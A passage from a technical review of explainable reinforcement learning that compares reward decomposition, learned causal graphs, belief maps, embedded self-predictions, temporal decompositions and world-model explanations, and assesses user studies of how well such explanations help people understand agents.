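The task was harder in Ms. Pac-Man, where the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, probably because Pac-Man can eat a ghost only after eating a pill. The researchers also measured how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked image as from the full one. It did so 84.6% of the time in Gopher but only 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the requirements for small and distinct masks, the Ms. Pac-Man figure rose to 88.2%, but the masks then covered most of the image and resembled each other. The requirements therefore made the masks in that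 game more readable but considerably less faithful to the agent's choices. In Gopher, the same requirements raised the figure from 79.9% to 84.6%.

The researchers again matched each mask to its reward by hand. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on their subjective assessment, and leave a user study to future work.

Their results for Monster-Treasure show the non-uniqueness problem in a trained system. In one state, the treasure is to the agent's right and the monster to its left. R-Mask predicted these rewards, with the true values in brackets:

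| Action | Treasure component | Monster component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2.288 (2) | −0.290 (0) | 1.998 (2) |
| left | 0.287 (0) | −2.189 (−2) | −1.902 (−2) |
| up | 0.312 (0) | −0.295 (0) | 0.017 (0) |
| down | 0.280 (0) | −0.262 (0) | 0.018 (0) |

The program has added about 0.3 to the treasure component of every action and subtracted a similar amount from the monster component. Each action's components still add up to nearly the right total, so the training signal does little to correct this.

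The shift mostly cancels when comparing the immediate rewards of two actions. But R-Mask also trains its component Q-values on these estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 0.29 at every step adds up to 2.9 over a long game, which is more than the treasure is worth. An action that prolongs the game would then seem to bring more treasure and more trouble with the monster, even if the agent met neither.

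Q-Mask, which was given the true components, learned better masks in this game. Its average distance from the ideal masks was 0.507, compared with 1.913 for R-Mask. This suggests that providing the reward types helps, although the two versions also train their masks differently.

### Discovering the causal graph

Yu and colleagues learn the graph of an action influence model from the agent's experience, but a person still supplies the variables and the reward function. Their method first learns one graph for all the actions. Its arrows run from the state variables and the action at one step to the state variables at the next step, and to outcomes such as a crash.

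For each possible arrow, the program runs a conditional independence test. It draws an arrow from input $u_i$ to output $v_j$ if $v_j$ still depends on $u_i$ when all the other inputs, $u_{-i}$, are held fixed:

$$u_i\to v_j\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u_i\not\perp v_j\mid u_{-i}$$

Suppose the delivery robot usually turns left when the right-hand corridor is crowded. A crowd on the right then predicts that the robot will soon be in the left corridor, but it is the turn that takes the robot there. Among steps in which the robot made the same turn, the crowd makes no difference to where it ends up, so the test draws no arrow from the crowd to the robot's location. The test does draw an arrow from the action, because the turn still affects the location when the crowd is the same.

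Yu and colleagues prove that this rule finds the correct arrows regardless of which policy collected the data, under two assumptions. The next-step variables must not affect each other within the step, and every independence in the data must come from a missing arrow rather than a coincidence.

The program then fits an equation for each output with an attention network, which gives every input a weight. Each state variable $i$ has a learned vector $k_i$, and the network for output $j$ turns the action into another vector, $q^j$. The weight of variable $i$ is

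$$\alpha_i^j=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q^j)}{1+\sum_{i'}\exp(k_{i'}\cdot q^j)}$$

where the sum runs over the state variables with an arrow to $j$. The action itself gets the remaining weight. If the exponentials for two variables are 6 and 1, their weights are 6/8 and 1/8, and the action gets 1/8.

These weights change with the action but not with the state. For any action, the program can therefore keep only the arrows whose weight exceeds a threshold, which turns the single graph into an action influence model. This requires no separate equations for each action, so it also works when actions are continuous. However, a variable with a low weight can still matter a lot, because the network multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the variable, and that vector may be large.

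To build a causal chain, the program finds every path from the present state to a reward in its simulation of the agent's next steps. In one chain from the StarCraft II task, Build-Marine, the agent builds supply depots, raising their number from 7 to 11. Two steps later the number of barracks rises from 1 to 3, and after four steps the number of marines rises from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6. The shortened explanation contains only the marines and the reward.

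For a "why not" question, the program simulates the rejected action, followed by the agent's policy, and lists how the outcome differs from that of the chosen action. This clearly improves on Madumal and colleagues' "optimal" values, whose origin was uncertain, but the answer can still be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

### How accurate the learned graph is

Yu and colleagues tested the graphs in a small artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and deliberately misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. The figure was 97.0% with a separate graph learned for each action, and 90.0% with attention but no independence tests.

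In Build-Marine, attention alone produced an obviously wrong explanation. The agent tends to have more supply depots later in the game, so the network gave the game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots. In effect, the explanation was that building depots brings their number to 4 because the time is 140. The independence tests removed the arrow from game time to the number of depots.

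The researchers also used the model to train agents on simulated experience. Its results were close to those of denser models that can't provide explanations. Compared with training without a model, agents learned faster in CartPole and in Lunar Lander with discrete actions, and they reached higher rewards in Build-Marine. In Lunar Lander with continuous actions, final rewards were similar but training was more stable.

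Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful when the same model trains the agent and explains it. This is partly right, because a mistake in the model can then affect the policy too. But the policy is a separate network that doesn't use the model when it chooses an action. Their Lunar Lander explanations also come from a model fitted after the agent was trained, with a stricter test for arrows than the one they used in training. The stricter test makes the graph sparser and easier to read, but they prove that it can't improve the model's predictions and may make them worse.

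### What the agent's own data can hide

The proof that the test works for any policy assumes that the data contain enough variation, but data from a trained agent often contain too little. Suppose the robot turns left exactly when the right-hand corridor is crowded. Among steps with the same crowding, the turn never varies, and vice versa, so the test finds no arrow from either the crowding or the turn to the robot's position.

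Yu and colleagues found such gaps in practice. In StarCraft II, more workers collect more minerals, but the learned graph for Build-Marine has no arrow from workers to money. They say this is because the agent explored too little of what happens when it builds more workers. In Lunar Lander, the graph has no cause for the rocket coming to rest, so no explanation includes that outcome. They conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the agent's policy.

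That conclusion doesn't follow. By their own account, the arrow is missing because the policy gave too few opportunities to discover it. This can happen when the agent never does something or when it always does it. If an excellent player kept the same number of workers in every game, the effect of workers on money would also go undetected, even if the player's whole strategy depended on that income.

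Exploration helps by adding variation. If the robot turned at random one time in ten, it would sometimes go right despite a crowd, and the arrow from the action would appear. Yu and colleagues repeat the tests during training so that new behaviour can add arrows. But random actions do not remove every false link, because two state variables can be correlated when both depend on earlier states. The program still has to hold the other inputs fixed.

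An intervention goes further, because the experimenter sets a variable directly. In a simulator, the experimenter could add workers and see whether income rises, even if the agent never builds any. Interventions can also test claims about the agent. According to Lu and colleagues, some people had concluded from saliency maps that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels through the brick wall. In 2020, Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks around a tunnel and the highlighted area disappeared, which was evidence against that conclusion.

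### Causal graphs without actions on the arrows

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) links counts of unit types, such as the agent's barracks and the enemy's heavy units, and leaves actions off the arrows. Each player in a real-time strategy game moves many units at once, so it makes little sense to credit a change to one action. For each pair of counts, the program estimates how one affects the change in the other, holding the remaining counts fixed. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates are all above zero or all below it. The program also controls for elapsed time, which guards against the mistake that Yu and colleagues saw with supply depots.

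In a small version of the strategy game MicroRTS, the model predicted the agent's action 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In CartPole, the tree did better, with 94.1% against the model's 91.4%. These figures cover only states in which the graph contained a cause for the action. The program built its MicroRTS graph in half a second, while two standard algorithms based on independence tests took 7 and 21 seconds. Yu and colleagues use neither algorithm, and their procedure needs just one test for each possible arrow.

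The method assumes that the recorded variables include everything relevant. That is doubtful for MicroRTS, because unit counts omit the units' positions. In a study with eight experienced players, predictions of what would happen next were right in 8 of 8 cases with the graph and in 4 of 8 with other tools. Zhang and colleagues describe this result as exploratory because the study was too small for a statistical comparison.

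*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a causal model that learns alongside the policy and scores each feature by how strongly the next state depends on it. Its scores varied 82% less than random ones. This is weak evidence, because a method that always gave the same scores would do even better on this measure. The scores also describe the environment rather than the agent's choice.

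### Choosing components or learning them

Any split whose components sum to the reward is correct, so the agent's experience cannot determine which one to use. The choice depends on what the reader of the explanation wants to know. A hospital might want the reward split by who gets hurt, but RD2's criterion of using few features does not favor that split.

The learned components that worked best were also ones the researchers already expected to find, such as sharks and divers or flags and cars. The researchers did not test whether other people could name the components that any of the three methods produced. In an unfamiliar task, someone would have to guess the names from saliency maps, which brings back the subjective interpretation that reward decomposition was supposed to avoid. There is much stronger evidence that learned splits speed up training than that they explain anything. If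 the reward code is available, splitting it by hand, or with a language model as in *TalkToAgent*, at least gives each component a definition that people can read.

A causal arrow, by contrast, can be false, because the person who draws the graph may be wrong about the environment. There is a good case for letting people choose the variables and learning the arrows from data, as Yu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both do. Zhang and colleagues considered learning the variables too, but decided against it because people would still have to group, prune and align the learned variables before using them.

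When people choose the variables, they may leave out some that affect what the agent does. Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of StarCraft II variables to six, and no explanation can mention the others, even if the agent reacts to them. But familiar variables make mistakes easier to find. Yu and colleagues knew what workers do, so they could see that the arrow from workers to money was missing. They would probably not have noticed if the program had learned its own unnamed variables.

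## What else can be learned to explain an action, and must it be learned during training?

A Q-value is the total reward an agent expects to follow from an action, and very different futures can have the same total. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) therefore argue that it is impossible to work out from an ordinary agent's Q-values which outcome it was aiming for. They conclude that the agent has to collect this information while it learns.

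### Equal Q-values, different outcomes

Their proof uses a small problem without discounting. From the start, one action leads to an upper state and the other to a lower state. In each state, one action ends the episode with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1. The start state is worth 2 whichever route the agent takes, so its value does not show which route the agent expects. Specifying the first action would identify the route here, but in a longer chain the routes can divide again later.

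Suppose the delivery robot turns left and reaches a junction, from which it can deliver to ward A or ward B. Either delivery earns 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. Two robots have learned the same Q-values of 9 for turning left and 10 for each ward, but one always breaks the tie by choosing ward A and the other by choosing ward B. "Why did it turn left?" therefore has a different answer for each robot, but a method that uses only the Q-values cannot distinguish them.

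The theorem covers only problems where several policies tie as optimal, but the ambiguity can also occur without a tie. At the original fork, the robot's Q-values were 12 and 10 whether it was taking a risk or avoiding one. We can't tell which it was doing from the Q-values alone, but at this fork we could work it out if we also knew the chances of a delivery and a collision in each corridor. We could also run the robot and see which ward it goes to.

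### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' own solution is to learn a *belief map* alongside the Q-function. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the map $\mathbf H(s,a)$ holds the discounted number of times that the agent expects to visit every state-action pair from then on. Khan and colleagues computed similar frequencies from a known model, whereas a belief map comes from experience. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the program applies the update

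$$\mathbf H(s,a)\leftarrow\mathbf H(s,a)+\alpha\big(\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma\,\mathbf H(s',a^*)-\mathbf H(s,a)\big),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ has a 1 for the present state and action and a 0 everywhere else. This is the Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward. Like drQ, it takes the next action from the total Q-value.

The map is *consistent* with the Q-function if multiplying every expected visit by its reward $R$ gives back the Q-value:

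$$\sum_{x,u}\mathbf H(s,a)[x,u]\,R(x,u)=Q(s,a)$$

For tables, Yau and colleagues prove that this equation holds after every update if both tables start at zero. Both sides are then zero at the start, and each update preserves the equality because it uses the same step size, next state and next action for both tables. The proof also requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state and action. Blackjack doesn't meet this condition because the result depends on the dealer's hidden cards, so the researchers added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

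Suppose the robot turns left without a reward and then delivers for a reward of 10, with a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Its first delivery raises the Q-value of delivering from 0 to 5 and the expected number of deliveries from 0 to 0.5. On the next trip, the Q-value of turning left becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and the expected number of deliveries in its belief map becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Both are far below the correct values of 9 and 0.9, but multiplying the expected number of deliveries by the reward still gives exactly the Q-value, since 0.225 × 10 = 2.25.

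Consistency therefore means that the map matches the Q-values even when both are wrong, which is useful for finding mistakes. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored experience. The second agent's map put too much weight on going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating further hands would not have revealed this, because the simulator deals cards with the correct probabilities.

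In the Taxi environment, where an agent picks up and delivers a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes, which is the kind of tie the proof depends on.

The consistency proof doesn't extend to deep networks, which start from random weights rather than zero. Belief maps are also very large. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so a full table needs 3,000 entries for each of its 3,000 state-action pairs, or 9 million in total. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting a few human concepts instead, such as a pinned knight in chess.

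### Computing the Q-value from named features

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, predict features that people have named, and also make the agent compute its Q-values from these predictions. The designer chooses the features, such as fuel use or damage to a base. One network, $Q_F$, predicts the discounted future total of each feature under the agent's own policy. Another network, the combining function $C$, turns these totals into a Q-value:

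$$Q(s,a)=C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

The researchers call this an embedded self-prediction (ESP) model. Training minimises two squared errors:

$$L_F=\big\|F+\gamma\,\bar Q_F(s',a^*)-Q_F(s,a)\big\|^2,\qquad L_C=\big(r+\beta\,\bar Q(s',a^*)-C(Q_F(s,a))\big)^2$$

Here $F$ is the list of feature values in the current step, β is the discount factor for rewards, and a bar marks an older copy of the network, as in a DQN. The action $a^*$ is the one with the highest Q-value in $s'$ according to the older copy. The program uses $L_F$ to adjust only the feature network and $L_C$ to adjust only the combining function. This stops training from changing what the feature predictions mean in order to improve the Q-values.

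Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and $C$ adds them up. In general, $C$ can be any function, so the differences between two actions' features no longer add up to the gap between their Q-values. Lin and colleagues solve this with *integrated gradients*. They move in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions $x_b$ to the chosen action's predictions $x_a$, and average the sensitivity of $C$ to each feature along the way. The contribution of feature $i$ is its difference multiplied by this average:

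$$c_i=(x_{a,i}-x_{b,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x_b+t(x_a-x_b)\big)\,dt,\qquad\sum_i c_i=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$$

Suppose the robot's combining function multiplies the number of deliveries by a punctuality score. The robot predicts 3 deliveries and a score of 4 on the left, and 5 deliveries and a score of 2 on the right, so the Q-values are again 12 and 10. Along the straight line between the two predictions, the average score is 3, so having two fewer deliveries contributes −2 × 3 = −6. The average number of deliveries is 4, so the better punctuality contributes 2 × 4 = +8. The two contributions add up to 2, the gap between the Q-values.

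The gap can also be divided in other ways. Changing the deliveries first and the punctuality afterwards gives −4 and +6, while the opposite order gives −8 and +10. Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if its contributions add up to the gap, and all three divisions satisfy this. The sizes of the bars in such a chart therefore depend partly on a mathematical convention, unlike those in an ordinary reward decomposition. To shorten a long chart, Lin and colleagues apply the same minimal sufficient explanation as before.

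They also prove that a tabular version of the method learns the optimal policy and arbitrarily accurate feature predictions. The proof assumes that the features determine the Q-values and that the older copies are updated rarely enough.

ESP agents did as well as ordinary DQNs in Lunar Lander and CartPole, over 10 training runs each. The researchers also built Tug of War, a strategy game in StarCraft II with thousands of actions, in which players buy buildings that send units down two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. An ESP agent with 17 features won nearly 100% of its games against its training opponent. A DQN that had the same network, including the 17-number bottleneck, but wasn't trained to predict features never learned to play.

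The explanations also exposed weaknesses in agents. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole without leaving the track, the agent pushed left when the cart was near the right edge, and the chart correctly showed the cart's position as the main reason. The researchers then mirrored the state, so that the cart was near the left edge. The agent still pushed left, and the chart now showed the pole's angle as the reason. The agent had evidently not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

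In one game of Tug of War, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane but bought just one building there, and lost. The damage it expected to inflict in the top lane contributed most to this choice. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training. The explanation correctly showed why the agent made its choice, although the agent's expectations about the game were wrong.

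An ESP agent chooses actions using its feature predictions, so its explanations are more likely to be faithful than those of a separate model. But the combining function might use a feature as a clue about the state. If the robot expects to use little energy only when it is near the charging dock, a prediction of low energy use could serve as a sign that the dock is close. The bar would then be labelled "energy" even if the agent's real advantage was being near the dock.

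### When the agent expects its rewards

A discounted total doesn't show when anything happens. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rewards it expects at each step are:

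| | Now | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because it gets some of the points sooner.

In *temporal reward decomposition*, the Q-network has one output for each of the next $N$ steps, $q_0$ to $q_{N-1}$, and a final output, $q_N$, for everything later. Training moves these outputs towards the following targets:

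$$q_0\to r,\qquad q_i\to\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a^*)\ \ (1\le i<N),\qquad q_N\to\gamma\big(q_{N-1}(s',a^*)+q_N(s',a^*)\big)$$

A reward three steps from now, for example, will be two steps away after the next action. As in drQ, $a^*$ is the action with the highest total. Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone did not produce the correct individual values, which makes sense because many sequences of rewards have the same sum.

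They tested the method on Atari agents with 40 future steps. In one state of Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, and in one state of Breakout, every 15 steps. Rewards in these examples were either 0 or 1, so the expected reward at a step (before discounting) was also the agent's estimated probability of getting one. In Seaquest, the predicted reward came slightly earlier if the agent fired at once than if it waited, and after that the two predictions converged. The researchers infer that if the agent does not fire now, it will probably fire soon afterwards.

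Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues use a related method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, but they also predict events, such as picking up a passenger. Let $G_h(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that an event should occur from now until $h$ steps later, and let $e$ be 1 if it occurs in the present step and 0 otherwise. The program learns $G_h$ for each horizon from the next shorter one:

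$$G_h(s,a)\leftarrow G_h(s,a)+\alpha\big(e+\gamma\,G_{h-1}(s',a')-G_h(s,a)\big),\qquad G_{-1}=0$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy chooses in $s'$. The probability of the event exactly $h$ steps from now is then $(G_h-G_{h-1})/\gamma^h$.

They tried this in a version of Taxi with limited fuel, in which traffic blocks one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi picking up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finishing after about 10, usually without refuelling. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel first, pick up the passenger after about 18 to 23 steps and finish after about 23 to 29. A user could learn from this that the plan changes between 9 and 10 units. Even with 10 units, the taxi might refuel, because it would go to the gas station if it met traffic early on.

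Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact probabilities and concluded that the explanations were reliable. The mean squared errors were at most 0.0006, but a low average error is easy to achieve here because most events have a probability near zero at most steps. The largest errors were between 0.12 and 0.28 for the actions the policy chose, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for the actions it rejected. A contrastive explanation also needs predictions for the rejected actions, so some of these explanations could be badly wrong.

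### The influence of each reward source

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an *influence predictor* for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. Its target is

$$U_c(s,a)\to|r_c|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward from source $c$. The program then simulates the agent's path and the path after the user's preferred action, and compares the average influence of each source along them. A template turns the result into a sentence, for example that going down would pass through a region influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer".

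The update resembles HRA's, because each predictor assumes that the agent will next take the action that is best for that predictor's own source. Since the absolute value turns penalties into rewards, falling down the stairs counts as the best action near them. The result therefore measures how quickly the agent could reach the stairs if it tried, not how likely it is to fall. In the grid environment, the predictors used a discount factor of 0.5, so each extra step away from a hazard halves its influence. An agent that never makes a false step loses nothing by walking past the stairs, so it must have some other reason for a detour, but the explanation would still be that the detour feels safer.

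Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested faithfulness by adding the positive influences, subtracting the negative ones and choosing the action with the highest total. This choice matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the influence values reached 76%. In states where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, the choice based on the total matched the agent's action 83% of the time.

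They also trained 15 influence predictors in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Over nine test runs, the combined predictions differed from the agent's own state values by 3.13% on average. However, finding a diamond earned 50 points and other achievements earned or lost at most 1, so an accurate diamond predictor could account for most of this agreement. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether the other predictors, such as those for zombies or wood, were accurate.

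### Predicting a different state

A *world model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can simulate what would have happened after another action, as in Yu and colleagues' causal chains. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out that such a simulation doesn't show why the agent didn't choose that action. They instead explain the choice with an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the action the user wanted.

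One method adds a *reverse world model* to DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on simulated experience. The forward model first predicts the state $s'$ that would follow the user's action $a$. The reverse model then generates an earlier state $s$ from which that action leads to $s'$. It trains on the same stored experience as the forward model, with the steps in reverse order. Its loss measures how far the generated image is from the real earlier one.

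By Bayes' rule, the distribution that the reverse model learns is

$$\Pr(s\mid s',a)\;\propto\;\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,d(s)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the chance that the agent took the action in that state during training, and $d(s)$ is how often the state occurred. The agent's policy therefore does affect the image. But a state can also be likely because the agent visited it often, even if the agent rarely chose that action there. An easy safeguard would be to feed the image back into the policy and see whether the agent now takes the action.

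In a study with 70 people, Singh and colleagues report that the images significantly improved understanding of the agent. The agent's task was to make coffee in a simulated kitchen, and each failure came from removing, moving or blocking an object. The agent had never seen such changes in training because the researchers had deliberately fitted it to a single arrangement. Showing what it "expected" here is therefore much like showing the kitchen it trained in. A robot trained in many kitchens would be a harder test, because several earlier states could lead to the same action.

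Simulated alternatives can also differ from the real outcome by chance, as well as because of the action. Suppose the robot turned left and met a crowd that had just left a meeting. A forward model that simulates turning right may leave the crowd out, so the two paths would differ in more than the turn. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, counterfactual reasoning requires reconstructing the hidden causes of what the agent observed, in addition to predicting forwards. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train world models that predict alternative outcomes under the same randomness as the real one. They use these models to improve learning, but the models could also improve explanations.

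### Learning the explanation afterwards

The methods differ in when the explanation model learns and in whether the agent uses it to choose actions:

| Explanation model | When it learns | Does the agent choose by it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief map | with the Q-function | no |
| Embedded self-predictions | with the policy | yes |
| Temporal reward decomposition | while retraining a finished agent | yes, after retraining |
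| Temporal policy decomposition | after the policy | no |
| Influence predictors | with the policy | no |
| Reverse world model | with the policy | no |

Whether the model has to learn during training depends on what it explains. The effects of a finished policy depend on the policy and its environment, so anyone who can run the policy can estimate them from new data. Ruggeri and colleagues did this by first training the taxi's policy with Q-learning and then training a separate predictor for each event. Their update doesn't require the policy itself to collect the data, as long as the data include every action in every state often enough. This matters for "why not" questions, because a finished policy rarely tries the actions it rejects.

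A world model can also be learned after training. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a robot that learned its world model and policy together, but states that this was unnecessary because the explanation needs only a model of how actions change the state. A world model can be used to answer questions that nobody thought of beforehand, whereas an event predictor covers only the events it was trained on. However, Ruggeri and colleagues warn that small errors accumulate when a world model simulates many steps, and they avoid this by predicting each future step directly.

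One can even estimate a finished policy's goals. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines an *intention quotient*, which measures how close a policy comes to the best policy for reaching a given outcome. If the best policy would reach the ward 90% of the time, a policy trying to avoid the ward would reach it 10% of the time, and the robot reaches it 70% of the time, the robot's quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that uses this measure, calls the difference of 0.8 between the two reference policies the robot's "agency" over the outcome. If the agency is small, the robot's actions barely affect the outcome and provide little evidence of any intention. But a high quotient can also be an accident. For example, if the way to the ward passes the charging dock, a robot going to the ward may seem to be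 aiming for the dock.

What the agent expected during training may be impossible to recover afterwards, because those expectations depended on data it may no longer have. New blackjack hands would show how often taking a card really leads to going bust, but not that the badly trained agent had overestimated this risk. Judged by those hands, its decision to stop early would look inexplicable. The belief map explains the decision because the map was trained on the same misleading data as the Q-values.

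Even this does not strictly require learning the map during training. The belief map doesn't affect what the agent learns, so a designer who had saved every update in order could replay them later and get the same map. For the table version, the match would be exact. However, few people keep such a record for a large agent.

Towers and colleagues chose another way to add an explanation to a finished agent, which was to retrain it. They took existing Atari DQNs as "teachers" and trained new "student" networks with a separate output for each future step. A student first learned from a million stored steps and then played four million more, with an extra loss term that rewarded it for imitating the teacher. The students' Q-values came close to the teachers', and in one run for each game their final scores were slightly higher:

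| Game | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Each game was run only once, so these scores show that the decomposition did no obvious harm, but not that it improves play. The predicted rewards also explain the student, which may act differently from its teacher in some states. They are therefore not a reliable account of the teacher, and an owner who wants these explanations should use the student instead.

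### The cost to performance

Belief maps and influence predictors learn from an agent's experience without affecting its choices, so they can't directly lower its score. They do use memory and computing time. A reverse world model adds a second network of 25 million parameters to a forward model of the same size.

Changing the Q-network itself is riskier, but the measured losses are small. The students in Towers and colleagues' experiments trained at 248 steps per second, about 10% slower than ordinary DQNs at 274, partly because they had to consult the teacher. SAC-D's worst-case slowdown was much larger.

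For embedded self-predictions, the greater risk is a poor choice of features. If the features leave out something that matters to the reward, no combining function can recover it, and the agent will play worse. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by including the variables the environment used to compute its reward and simple facts about how an episode ended. But more features did not always help. In Tug of War, the agent with 131 features learned less steadily than the one with 17.

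## Do explanations of single actions help people understand an agent?

To find out whether explanations help people understand an agent, researchers have to run experiments in which some participants receive explanations and others don't.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University who did not study computer science and had never taken an AI course. Participants watched the agent that attacks one of four quadrants each turn, and eight of them noticed that its estimates were over-cautious. The control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and its score. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw a bar for each of the agent's six component Q-values, and a fourth saw both.

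Each participant worked through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each decision, they looked at the map, predicted what the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's action and, unless they were in the control group, an explanation of it, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants wrote a description of how the agent makes its decisions, which the researchers marked against a list of ideas.

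The group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = .005). A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below .05. The groups that saw only one explanation did not do significantly better than the control group, but with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who had not (p = .012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = .086).

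Reward bars and saliency maps also seemed to draw attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaves differently when it is about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. The first difference is convincing, but a split of 10 to 5 could easily be due to chance.

A quarter of the marks were for the idea that the agent maximises its score, and the bars show every choice as a sum of scores. Part of the bars' advantage may therefore come from teaching people how such agents work in general, rather than anything specific to this one.

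### Too much information

No type of explanation was consistently best for predicting the agent's actions. Accuracy varied between decisions and did not improve during the session. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group were right without help. At others, the agent did something counterintuitive and no group did better than guessing. For example, it once attacked an enemy elsewhere when it could have saved a friend, and 77% of participants got this wrong. Most of those who got it right (68%) had seen reward bars.

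At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of them, a control participant reasoned correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, such as the agent's own health and whether each object was a friend or an enemy, and more of them chose the wrong target.

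Anderson and colleagues conclude that too much information can overwhelm people, but the three decisions are weak evidence for this. With four groups, there is about a one in twelve chance that one particular group will come last and another particular group first on any given decision, so we would expect this to happen by chance on about one of 14 decisions.

The time people took is better evidence. At every decision, showing both explanations together added more time, relative to the control group, than the sum of what each added alone. The group that saw both also accounted for 63% of the timeouts, although the limit was 8 minutes for most decisions. The researchers suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they want one.

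### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues tested action influence models on 120 online crowd workers, split equally into four groups. One group only watched the agent play StarCraft II. Another received "relevant variable" explanations, which use one of Khan and colleagues' templates to state that an action is likely to increase some variable. A third received explanations from the action influence model, and a fourth received a more detailed version whose graph included smaller actions.

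Participants watched five short clips. Those in the explanation groups could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action and received an answer in words, along with the relevant part of a graph. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
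|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The action influence model did significantly better than no explanation (p = .006) and than relevant variables (p = .034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either (p = .097 and p = .316), but it was not significantly worse than the simpler model.

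Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, which makes the lower scores look poor. However, the means barely changed when the researchers gave no points for that answer, so people must have used it rarely. The action influence group predicted about 5.5 of the eight clips correctly, a modest but useful improvement over the 4.2 for the group without explanations.

The explanations probably taught these people how StarCraft II works, since the model's "why" answers leave out the agent's policy. Someone who knows that barracks train marines and that marines attack can often guess what a sensible player will do next. That knowledge would help people predict any competent agent, but it could mislead them about one that plays badly. A study could test this by showing people two agents with different strategies in the same game and asking them to predict what each will do.

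### Adding the later action

The same researchers tested their newer model in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Its explanations add an action that the agent is likely to take later. They recruited 90 crowd workers and built three scenarios with StarCraft II's graphics, in which the agent fights an enemy, rescues a missing unit, or builds something with the participant. Each person saw all three, with a different type of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario. For the building task, participants had to say what they should do next to support the agent.

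| Scenario | No explanation | Action influence model | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Shared task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations produced significantly more correct answers than no explanation in all three scenarios. They did significantly better than the original action influence model only in the shared task (p < .001).

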